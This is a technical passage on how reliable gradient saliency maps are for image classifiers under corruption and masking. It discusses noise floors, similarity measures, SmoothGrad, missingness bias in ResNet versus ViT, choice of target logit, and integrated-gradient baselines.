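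A deliberate search finds worse cases. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, look for the neighbouring image that changes the explanation $f$ most in relation to its distance from the original:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

Researchers found a nearly indistinguishable copy of a bull mastiff photograph that had a remarkably different gradient map, although a ResNet gave both images the same label with almost the same probability (0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the copy). The search was practical for only a few natural images, and a worst case is weak evidence about the effects of frost or lens noise. Still, the example shows that a map can change greatly when the prediction barely changes.

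Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient correctly gives the network's local sensitivity at both images, and that the two maps differ because the network itself behaves differently at two nearby points. If that is right, a network that behaves more consistently at nearby points should have steadier maps. Adversarially trained networks, whose training includes images with small changes chosen to cause errors, do have steadier maps. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared such networks with ordinary ones on 1,735 images that all of them classified correctly. The plain gradients of the adversarially trained networks showed visible structures, such as the outline of a goblet, without any smoothing.

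After Bansal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images, the rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 36 times higher for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the average for ordinary networks must have been below 0.03, and dividing by a number that small produces a large ratio. The ratio is therefore less informative than the near-zero correlation itself, which shows that the noise almost completely reshuffled the pixel rankings in the ordinary networks' maps. The adversarially trained ResNet was also less accurate, scoring 56.25% on ImageNet against 75.59% for the ordinary one. Its map can't replace the ordinary network's map, because it explains a different model.

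### Checking that the map depends on the network

Before looking for a small change, we should check that the map depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model randomisation test for this. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compares the map with the original at every stage. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain anything the network learned in training.

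The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, fails, and so does its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients and gradient times input give mixed results. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, a bird remained recognisable in their maps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high for absolute values, but it fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image's structure shows through. On a corrupted image, the texture of the damage could show through too.

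Passing the weight randomisation test is necessary but far from sufficient for trusting a saliency map. A map of random dots would pass, because it is different every time. For a map as unsteady as the vanilla gradient, a large change after randomisation is meaningful only if a harmless change to the image, with the weights fixed, changes the map much less.

### The noise floor and how to measure it

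That comparison requires the noise floor. To measure it, we make a change that should not matter, such as randomly raising or lowering each pixel by one brightness level out of 256, and confirm that the target logit has hardly moved. Then we recompute the map and compare it with the original. About 20 repetitions per image give a usable estimate. Each combination of network and map method needs its own noise floor, because a shared one would give an adversarially trained ResNet and an ordinary one the same tolerance.

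Some studies use a fixed threshold instead. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* counts two maps as different if their structural similarity is below 0.99, a threshold from 2023 based on how similar images look to people. Given the fragility results above, an invisible change to the image could easily bring the similarity between its vanilla gradient maps before and after the change below 0.99.

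After measuring the noise floor, we corrupt the chosen patches several times with different random seeds, keeping their positions and the severity fixed. This shows how much the result depends on one particular pattern of noise. If the corruption is a blur with no random component, we can vary its width slightly instead. We also keep the target class the same throughout.

Four measures are useful for comparing the maps:

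| Measure | What it compares | Value for unrelated maps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | The order of all pixels by score | About 0 | Thousands of unimportant pixels dominate it |
| Top-k overlap | The k highest-scoring pixels | k divided by the number of pixels | A shift by one pixel counts as a complete miss |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Brightness and pattern in small windows | No fixed value | Depends on window size and smoothness |
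| Share inside the patches | The damaged area's portion of all attribution | Not a similarity measure | Ignores where the rest of the attribution moves |

The last measure is the SUM score from the comparison of ResNet and DeiT. SSIM is the least self-explanatory of the four. For two windows $a$ and $b$ at the same position in the two maps, *Mask and Restore* (2023) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

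where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The result lies between −1 and 1, and larger windows tend to bring it closer to zero.

The measures can disagree completely about whether the same maps have changed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a randomisation test on the CNN VGG16 in which one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, indicating almost no change, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56, indicating a considerable one. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of its own randomisation test, citing a finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can remain deceptively high because structure from the input survives.

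Smooth maps can make other similarity measures misleading too. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a vision transformer and compared saliency maps from before and after. For one method, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like near-perfect agreement, but their rank correlation was −0.163 and their top 10% of positions overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. The test used only 28 images, but the exact values don't affect the general point that a similarity score is hard to interpret without both the noise floor and the score for unrelated maps. It is also best to choose the main measure before seeing the results, because one of several measures is likely to show a difference by chance.

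### From one image to a hundred pairs

For a small corrupted area, the share inside the patches is usually the most direct measure. It varies widely between photographs, because the patches may cover an eye in one and empty sky in another. We therefore compare each corrupted image with its own clean version:

$$d_i = \mathrm{share}_i(\text{corrupted}) - \mathrm{share}_i(\text{clean}), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

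Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences over $n$ images, and SE is the standard error of their mean.

In a hypothetical example, four corrupted patches cover 2.04% of the image. Their share of the gradient varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and the corruption lowers that share by 0.3 points. In one image, this shift is only half the standard deviation, so nobody could see it in the map. With 100 independent images and one seed each, the standard error is $0.6/\sqrt{100} = 0.06$ points. The shift is then five standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of about −0.42 to −0.18 points.

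About 32 images would be enough to detect this shift in four out of five experiments at the 5% significance level. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points would take about 280 images.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the corruption has the same true effect on every image. If the effect varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.0$ and the standard error rises to 0.10. More seeds per image reduce only the 0.6-point component. Using ten seeds for each of the 100 images lowers the standard error to 0.08, while spreading the same 1,000 maps over 1,000 images lowers it to 0.03. Repeated seeds on one photograph do not count as independent images, and neither do frames from the same video.

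A clear shift in saliency inside the corrupted patches still has two possible explanations. The network may treat damaged patches differently, or a strong change anywhere in the image may change the whole map. To separate these, we corrupt four other patches at the same severity and measure the share of saliency in the original four. If that share falls by just as much, damage to the original four explains little of the shift.

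To compare two networks, we have to measure both shifts on the same photographs and estimate the difference between them, with its own standard error. A statistically clear shift in only one network does not show that the two differ, because a higher noise floor may hide a similar shift in the other.

These methods don't work for a single photograph with a real smudge, because there is no clean version to subtract and the smudge occurs only once. The noise floor can still show to what extent the map is readable, but differences smaller than that floor can't be interpreted. An average over a hundred images shows what the network tends to do, but not whether it did so in this case.

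### What averaging over noisy copies recovers

SmoothGrad seems made for this problem, since it averages maps over noisy copies of one image and should reveal small effects without a large set of photographs. The averaging has an exact meaning, set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). If the maps keep their signs, then under mild conditions

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla \tilde{S}_\sigma(x), \qquad \tilde{S}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

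SmoothGrad thus estimates the gradient of a smoothed score. Averaging more noisy copies reduces the random error, which is about seven times smaller with 50 independent copies than with one. It does not reduce the gap between the smoothed score and the original, which tends to grow with the noise level $\sigma$. The estimate also requires signed gradients. If we take absolute values before averaging, positive and negative fluctuations no longer cancel, and part of the noise stays in the map as a constant background.

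Measurements on clean images fit this account. Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, finds that stronger smoothing makes maps less dependent on the randomness of training but moves them further from the plain gradient. Muzellec and colleagues tested ResNet50 on 1,280 ImageNet images and found that SmoothGrad mainly improved stability. It reduced the instability score from 0.67 to 0.22, while the faithfulness score, based on inserting and deleting pixels, rose only from 0.18 to 0.23.

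Smoothing can blur a small effect in two ways. First, according to *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), noise in a CNN's input shifts attributions to neighbouring positions, so their average spreads out. A shift of a few pixels hardly matters for an entire object but can move a noticeable part of the attribution across the edge of a 16-pixel patch.

Second, SmoothGrad adds noise to the clean image as well as the corrupted one, which makes the clean and corrupted patches more alike. Suppose the corruption is noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and SmoothGrad adds another 0.15. The comparison is then between noise levels of 0.15 and about 0.21, rather than 0 and 0.15. A noise level of 15% is ordinary, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5 to 20% with about 50 copies, close to the original recommendation.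 Smilkov and colleagues chose their settings by eye, which is a poor way to tell whether a shift of 0.3 points remains after smoothing.

Bansal and colleagues warn that smoothing can make different classifiers look alike. As they increased the number of copies to 800, the SmoothGrad map of an ordinary ResNet became up to 1.4 times more similar, by SSIM, to the plain gradient of the adversarially trained ResNet. But if both networks really use the goblet, removing noise from one map should also make the two more similar. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because nobody knows how similar the correct maps would be.

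For small corrupted areas, averaging over photographs is therefore the safer choice, because it doesn't alter the individual maps. SmoothGrad can serve as a second measurement, with a low noise level and the same noise patterns added to the clean and corrupted versions so that part of the random error cancels in the difference. The setting can be checked on a known effect, such as the extra gradient found in DeiT-small on adversarial patches. If smoothing erases that effect, it will not preserve a weaker one.

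## Large corrupted areas: what happens to the prediction and its gradient

Averaging over many photographs can reveal the effect of a small corrupted patch because the network usually still gives the same label. When the corruption covers a quarter or half of the image, less of the object is visible, so the network often changes its prediction or becomes less confident. The map may then explain a class unrelated to the photograph. The gradient is also computed at an off-manifold input, an image unlike those in the training data, and training never determined how the network should behave on such images. Any of these problems can make a map look meaningless, and each has a different remedy.

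### Lost evidence and added evidence

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) used a method called layer masking to separate the loss of the covered content from the effect of the cover's own colour and edges. Layer masking passes the mask through a CNN together with the image. Before each convolution or pooling step, it fills a narrow strip along the edge of the hidden region with averages of neighbouring visible values, so the filters don't meet a sharp edge. With random 16-pixel patches removed this way, ResNet-50 kept over 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of the image missing. Its accuracy fell much faster when the patches were painted grey, and faster still when they were black.

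If the missing patches are scattered, the visible half of a photograph usually contains enough evidence to name the object, and much of the damage comes from the fill. The arrangement of the patches matters too. With a plain fill, accuracy fell faster when Balasubramanian and Feizi removed patches at random than when they removed the most salient ones first. Their explanation is that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the most salient patches tend to lie next to each other. A van parked in front of a cyclist forms no such grid, but it may hide nearly all the evidence. We can't tell from the corrupted fraction alone whether the problem is the pattern made by the fill or the loss of evidence.

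The added edges probably affect the gradient as well as the predicted label. Balasubramanian and Feizi show strong activations along the edge of a grey square after the first block of layers in ResNet-50. The derivative can pass through the ReLUs that these activations switch on, so the gradient at a visible pixel near the edge can change even though the pixel has not.

### How black patches turn a flatworm into a crossword

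*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for the error that arises when a model treats the fill or shape of a masked area as image content. In one example, ResNet-50 correctly recognises a flatworm, but blacking out some patches changes its prediction to a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches are missing.

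Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Both networks were trained on ordinary photographs, varied only by random crops and flips. The researchers removed 16-by-16-pixel patches step by step, either at random, most salient first or least salient first. They used a ResNet-50 saliency map to rank the patches for both networks.

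Removing a patch meant painting it black for ResNet-50, but for ViT-S it meant dropping the patch's token, the vector that represents it in the network. Self-attention works on any number of tokens, so the remaining ones can go through the network with their original position information. This avoids introducing a fill colour or artificial edges.

With half of the patches blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the 1,000 classes, as they should for this set of photographs. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, which suggests that the black squares did more harm than the loss of content.

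A changed prediction can still be sensible, for example if a network confuses two breeds of dog once the head is hidden. Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how closely each new label was related to the original. By the time they had masked 25% of the image (49 of 196 patches), ResNet-50's predictions had become largely unrelated to the image, while ViT-S still predicted related classes. The similarity score covers only images whose label changed, so this result does not mean that ResNet-50 failed on every image at that level of masking.

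Other fills gave much the same result, including the average colour of the data set, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but did not remove it. Blur also leaves some of the content in place, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred photograph. Very large patches also reduced the bias. The bias appeared in other CNNs and with irregular regions in place of squares. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues covered the people in 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects the networks still detected. The list of other objects changed more often for ResNet-50 than for ViT-S.

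Training CNNs on masked images makes their predictions more stable under masking. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half of the patches missing from each training image. The new ResNet-50 kept its predictions under masking far better than the original, whereas ViT-S with dropped tokens behaved much the same with or without this training. But the retrained ResNet-50 is a different network, so an explanation of its predictions may not hold for the original.

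The main comparison is also limited because the two networks received different inputs. ResNet-50's had black squares where ViT-S's had nothing, so we can't tell how much of ViT-S's advantage comes from its architecture and how much from the missing fill. An experiment in the appendix partly addresses this by giving ViT-S blackened pixels too. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than with dropped tokens, so both factors seem to matter. Token dropping also requires knowing which patches to drop, which is harder with frost on a lens than in an experiment.

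### Transformers with blackened patches

A ViT can be less biased by masking than ResNet-50 and still be too biased. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a ViT to find tumours in brain scans and blacked out patches of the input. In one scan, the network correctly predicted a tumour but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, the errors also leaned towards "healthy", which is dangerous in medicine.

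Following Jain and colleagues, they measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after masking. If $p_c$ is the share of clean images that receive class $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of masked images that do, the bias is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Suppose a network labels 50% of clean scans and 90% of masked scans "healthy", and the rest "tumour". The bias is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$, with natural logarithms. A value of zero means that the overall shares have not changed, but individual predictions may have, as when equal numbers of scans switch from "tumour" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumour".

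Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without changing the network, by replacing its logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked image agrees with the original prediction for the clean one. This often reduced the bias more than retraining or a modified transformer did, and they conclude that missingness bias is largely a superficial problem in the outputs.

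That conclusion can't be extended to gradient maps without further evidence. The gradient of the corrected logit for class $i$ is $\sum_j W_{ij}\nabla z_j$, a weighted sum of the gradients of the original logits. This sum can cancel a pattern that all the classes share, but it can't add information that none of the original gradients contained. The map may therefore be as hard to read as before, even when the label has been corrected.

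### LIME maps that do no better than chance

Some saliency methods create masked images themselves, so missingness bias can distort their maps even when the original photograph is undamaged. Jain and colleagues examined one such method, local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME). LIME repeatedly masks random regions of an image, records the network's output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which regions are visible. Each region's weight becomes its saliency score. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 masked versions of each image and recorded the logit of the originally predicted class for each one.

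The first experiment tested whether the fill colour affects the explanation. It used eight colours and, for each of the 28 pairs of colours, measured how many top-ranked patches the two LIME maps shared. For ResNet-50, the overlap was hardly greater than for random maps. ViT-S with dropped tokens had to give the same map every time because it never receives a fill colour.

The second test asked whether the top-ranked patches matter to the network. Jain and colleagues removed them and counted how many predictions stayed the same. They did this with four kinds of map:

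- the LIME map of the network under test,
- the LIME map of a network with the same architecture but a different random seed in training,
- the LIME map of the other architecture,
- a random map.

For ViT-S, removing the image patches marked by its own map changed the most predictions. The map from a second ViT-S with a different seed had the next largest effect, while the ResNet-50 map and the random map had little effect. For ResNet-50, all four maps changed predictions at roughly the same rate, so its own map was about as effective as a random one. Another masking method, which finds the important area by optimisation, did no better on ResNet-50.

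The ResNet-50 maps may still contain information. The test also removes patches by painting them black, and if black squares change the prediction wherever they lie, no map can score well. With the retrained ResNet-50, which tolerates black squares, the network's own map did score higher. The experiment casts as much doubt on the usual way of testing saliency maps as on LIME. It did not include vanilla gradients of masked images, so it provides only indirect evidence about them.

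### Which class the map explains

Suppose a photograph shows a husky, but the network labels it a malamute. Then half of the patches turn black, and the label becomes "crossword puzzle". There are now three reasonable target classes:

| Target class | In the example | What the map shows for the damaged image |
|---|---|---|
| True class | Husky | Which pixels affect the score of the correct answer |
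| Originally predicted class | Malamute | Which pixels still affect the score of the network's earlier answer |
| Predicted class | Crossword puzzle | Which pixels affect the score of the network's current answer |

On a clean image that the network classifies correctly, all three are the same class, so the choice between them is easy to overlook. To find the cause of an error, we need the map for the predicted class. If that map highlights the area around the black squares, it may correctly explain why the prediction is wrong. The map for the true class is better for checking whether that class's score is still sensitive to the object.

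The class predicted for the original image is the better target for measuring stability. If the target follows the new prediction instead, the map may change because of the corruption or only because the class switched. When Gu and colleagues corrupted 82% of the patches, the prediction switched about twice as often for ResNet50 as for DeiT-small, so a stability test that used the new prediction would partly reflect ResNet50's lower accuracy.

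A fixed target has a drawback too. If the probability of "malamute" has fallen to 0.1%, its logit may still have a clear gradient, but the pixels that gradient highlights have little influence on the current prediction. We could analyze only images whose predicted label stays the same after corruption, but these are likely to be easier photographs or ones where the damage missed the object. To compare two networks fairly, we would then need to use only images on which both keep their original prediction.

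When the label has changed, the difference between two logits is often more informative than either one:

$$\nabla\big(S_{\text{crossword}} - S_{\text{malamute}}\big) = \nabla S_{\text{crossword}} - \nabla S_{\text{malamute}}$$

This map shows which pixels affect how much higher the network scores the new label than the old one. It also avoids a problem with logits described below.

### How the display can hide a smaller gradient

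To show a saliency map as a picture, software commonly divides all its values by the largest one:

$$\hat{M}_i = \frac{M_i}{\max_j M_j}$$

Every map then has a brightest point of 1, however large or small the gradient was. If the damage makes the gradient a hundred times smaller everywhere, the two pictures are identical. If the gradient shrinks only on the object, the picture becomes misleading in another way, as these invented values show:

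| Image | Gradient on the object | Gradient in the background | Background brightness after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Damaged | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% |

The background looks ten times brighter on the damaged image although its gradient is unchanged. A viewer would say the map had become noisy, when the network had become less sensitive to the object. This could produce the kind of map that Gu and colleagues called "very noisy", although nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often it happens. Capping the values at the 99th percentile doesn't solve the problem if each map gets its own cap. The SUM score also misses an overall fall in the gradient, because it divides by the total.

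The remedy is to show both maps on the scale of the clean one and to report how much the total has changed:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i M_i(\text{damaged})}{\sum_i M_i(\text{clean})}$$

We should compare two networks by their values of $r$ rather than their raw totals. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles its gradients without changing any predicted label, so raw totals from different networks are not on a common scale.

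The size of the gradient also depends on whether we differentiate the logit or the probability. With only two classes, the earlier formula for the derivative of a probability reduces to

$$\nabla P_1 = P_1(1-P_1)\,(\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$$

The factor in front is 0.0099 when $P_1$ is 0.99 and 0.25 when $P_1$ is 0.5. If the damage lowers $P_1$ from 0.99 to 0.5, the probability map therefore becomes about 25 times stronger even if the gradients of both logits stay the same. If the damage pushes $P_1$ down to 0.01, the factor returns to 0.0099. A weak probability map can mean that $P_1$ is close to 1 or close to 0, and we have to look at $P_1$ to know which.

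### One classifier, many possible logit maps

Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because a probability can rise merely through changes in the other classes. But the logit has a weakness of its own, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out. Suppose we add the same function $g(x)$ of the image to all the logits. The softmax then gives

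$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = P_c(x)$$

so all the probabilities stay the same for every possible image. The gradient of each logit, however, changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. If $g$ is 100 times the value of one pixel in the corner, that pixel becomes extremely bright in the map for every class, although it has no effect on any prediction.

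This can happen even if nobody adds such a function on purpose, because the training loss is computed from the network's probabilities and leaves the part shared by all logits largely unconstrained. Two networks can therefore classify images identically and still have different logit maps. This is a serious problem when comparing ResNet with DeiT by their logit gradients, because some of the visible difference may be unrelated to classification. The difference between two logits is not affected, because $g$ cancels out.

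The gradient of the training loss also cancels $g$, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that it has other problems. Adding a rapid oscillation such as $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_i)$ to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change the derivative with respect to $x_i$ by as much as 10. When the network classifies an image confidently, the gradient of the loss is also close to zero, so small disturbances can dominate it.

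Logit gradients often highlight the object, which is surprising given how freely the logits can vary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier also learns, without being trained to, how typical an image is of each class. In this view, $e^{S_c(x)}$ acts as an unnormalised probability density for images of class $c$, and the logit gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by training one ResNet-18 to model this density better and another to model it worse. The first had clearer gradient maps and the second had the noisiest. But the second was more accurate, at 74.87% against 72.20%, so clearer maps do not indicate a better classifier. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 78.01%.

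They found that the ordinary network assigned a higher density, on average, to images with added noise than to the originals. Since the density comes directly from the logit, a class's logit can rise as noise is added, and this rise need not mean that the evidence for the class has grown. They therefore recommend that tests which alter pixels track probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. Jain and colleagues used LIME with logits, so this concern also applies to their LIME scores, but not to their count of changed labels.

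### Gradients off the manifold

Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of 150,528 pixel values look like photographs. Researchers often picture natural images as a thin, curved surface, called the image manifold, within the space of all possible arrangements. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight turn of the dog's head, stay on the surface and produce another plausible photograph. Most other changes lead off the surface and look like static. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) found in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* that saliency maps tend to look more meaningful the more closely they follow directions along the surface. They tested this on five data sets, including chest X-rays.

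Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain when a network's gradient does so. At a photograph $x$ on the manifold, we can split the gradient of an output $f$ into a part along the surface and a part pointing away from it, $\nabla f = g_{\text{on}} + g_{\text{off}}$. Now add a little random noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. For small noise, the output changes by about $\nabla f^\top u$, and the average squared change is

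$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big] \approx \sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$$

If we keep only the part of the noise that points away from the surface, the average squared change is about $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The ratio of the two is

$$\rho = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

When $\rho$ is small, unnatural changes barely affect the network's output or, equivalently, the gradient lies almost entirely along the surface. By comparison, if the surface had 1,000 dimensions, a gradient pointing in a random direction would have over 99% of its squared length off the surface and would look like static.

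The paper's experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. Without robustness training, the networks reacted more strongly to steps off the manifold than to steps along it. Moderate robustness training reversed this, and the gradients came to resemble those of an image generator trained on the same kind of pictures. With too much robustness training, the networks stopped reacting to natural changes as well, and both accuracy and the resemblance dropped. These results concern how natural a gradient looks. An ordinary network's gradient can look like static and still be correct, because the network really is sensitive to static.

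The result also applies only to small changes around images on the manifold. A photograph with half its patches blacked out is far from the manifold, so there is no surface at that point for the gradient to lie along. Srinivas and colleagues note that even the best possible classifier is undefined off the manifold, because no class produces such images. Gradients plausibly become erratic there, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

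Jain and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 still suffered from missingness bias, although networks of this kind have steadier gradient maps. Robustness to small changes evidently does not guarantee sensible behaviour under large ones. They also found that ViT-S coped well with dropped tokens although it had trained only on complete images, so an unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. Failure seems to depend more on what the unfamiliar part contributes than on its unfamiliarity, and a dropped token contributes nothing.

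### When a map that looks like noise may be right

A noisy saliency map may accurately reflect a network that has no stable reason for its output. Suppose the label of a badly damaged photograph of a dog switches from "carton" to "maze" to "lampshade" whenever we add a trace of noise. Then no part of the image consistently supports the label. Scattered dots would correctly show that many unrelated pixels can move the score, while a neat heatmap over the dog's head would be wrong. On this view, smoothing the map or switching to a more robust network would hide from users that the prediction can't be trusted.

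This argument is convincing if the network is unstable, but a stable network could produce the same speckled map if the gradient doesn't reflect the reason for its prediction. ResNet-50 predicts crosswords and mazes for many different photographs with black squares, which suggests that it responds consistently to the grid. The score may have levelled off, so that small changes to the grid don't affect it but removing the grid would. The scattered dots would then show the gradient correctly without showing that the prediction depends on the grid.

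We can tell the two apart by experimenting on the damaged image. We keep the network's current prediction as the target class and first repeat the prediction with faint noise and with new random patterns of the same damage. If the label keeps changing, the noisy map fits the network's behaviour. If the label stays the same, we look for a part of the image that controls it. Because we have the clean photograph, we can restore some of the hidden patches, or soften the edges of the black squares, and record how the target class's probability changes. Blacking out more patches would be a bad test here because it might make the image look even more like a crossword.

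We then check whether the map ranks the controlling regions above others of the same size. The LIME study's four-way comparison is a good template, with the network's own map compared against those of a twin network, another architecture and chance. This check works only if changing random regions usually leaves the label unchanged. If a region clearly controls the label but the map ranks it no higher than chance would, the map has missed a stable reason for the label.

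The result can also fall between the two readings if the label stays the same whatever we change, perhaps because the network gives that label to almost any image it can't recognise. A weak and scattered gradient would then be reasonable, and we could use the total $r$ to help detect this case. Failing to find a controlling region is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search may have missed a combination of regions.

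Nobody appears to have run this experiment on gradient maps of heavily corrupted photographs. When black squares cover parts of an image, ResNet-50's predictions cluster on crosswords and mazes, so a noisy map more likely fails to show the network's reason than reflects the lack of one. There is no comparable evidence for heavy blur or noise across the whole image, where the network may have no stable reason to show.

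## What each gradient method draws over a hidden region

A saliency map may be dark over a blacked-out part of a photograph because the network ignores that area, or because the method multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value, which is zero for black. To tell which, we need to know how each method handles the filled-in pixels.

### A score with two hidden pixels

Take an image of three pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a network that computes the score

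$$f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 - x_1x_3$$

Pixel 1 is visible and white, so $x_1 = 1$. A black occluder covers the other two, so $x_2 = x_3 = 0$ and the score is 1. The vanilla gradient, with its signs kept, is

$$\nabla f = (1 - x_3,\; 2,\; -x_1) = (1, 2, -1)$$

Pixel 2, which is hidden, has the highest value. This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because lightening the pixel by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.2. But the value describes the network's response to a change in the fill, and is calculated without using what is behind the occluder.

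Gradient times input gives $(1, 0, 0)$, because both hidden pixels are zero. Integrated gradients also gives $(1, 0, 0)$ from a black baseline, since only pixel 1 changes along the path. From a white baseline, pixel 1 stays the same and the two hidden pixels each change by −1. The average derivatives along that path are $(0.5, 2, -1)$, so the result is $(0, -2, 1)$. The table adds two more baselines.

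| Map | Visible pixel 1 | Hidden pixel 2 | Hidden pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, mid-grey baseline | 0.375 | −1 | 0.375 |
| Average of the black and white baselines | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The network and the image are the same in every row, so a blank area in such a map can be an effect of the baseline and is not evidence that the network ignores the region. With the white baseline, even the visible pixel gets a value of zero, because that pixel is white. The value of −2 for pixel 2 is also correct, because changing that pixel from white to black lowers the output by two points.

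*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) looks separately at the two factors of integrated gradients, the difference between image and baseline and the accumulated gradient along the path. This lets us find the cause of a blank area. For the black baseline, the difference is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the accumulated gradient is $(1, 2, -0.5)$. The network was sensitive to pixel 2 along the whole path, and the map shows zero there only because the difference is zero. On a real photograph, a large accumulated gradient under a blank area likewise means that the network was sensitive to the area and that it is blank because it matches the baseline.

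### Black, grey, blurred and noisy fills

Preprocessing determines which colour of occluder disappears from maps made with gradient times input, or with integrated gradients and a zero baseline. Herdt and colleagues set their baseline to zero after normalisation, so it corresponds to grey in the original ImageNet photographs, although they call it a black image. A grey occluder therefore disappears from a map made with this baseline, but a black one does not.

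If we paint the two hidden pixels of the example mid-grey instead of black and keep the black baseline, integrated gradients gives $(0.75, 1, -0.25)$. Hidden pixel 2 has the highest value, although the grey fill contains no more information about the object than the black one did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the general problem that, with a zero baseline, the map mixes a pixel's importance to the model with its difference from zero.

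The vanilla gradient has no such factor, so the fill affects it only through the network, for example by switching different ReLUs on. Most neighbourhoods inside a large flat area are identical, and a CNN's gradient may form a regular grid there. Several of the values compared in max pooling may also be equal. The derivative is then undefined, and a software convention determines which cell receives the gradient, so part of the pattern can come from that convention.

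Filling a hidden region with noise usually makes the gradient there irregular. Gradient times input multiplies that gradient by the noise, so the noise's texture appears on the map. If the region is blurred instead, the product contains a smooth remnant of the original content. Ancona and colleagues consider it unclear how much of the sharpness of gradient-times-input maps comes from the sharpness of the image.

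Another source of blank areas is a programming choice. If the code multiplies the image $x$ by a mask $m$ to get $z = m \odot x$ and then differentiates with respect to $x$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = m_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_i}$$

The mask is zero inside the hidden region, so the gradient with respect to the original image is zero there and the map is blank for every network. To measure sensitivity to the fill, we have to differentiate with respect to the masked image $z$. When a vision transformer drops the tokens for hidden patches, those patches have no input to differentiate, and the blank area correctly shows that they can't affect the score.

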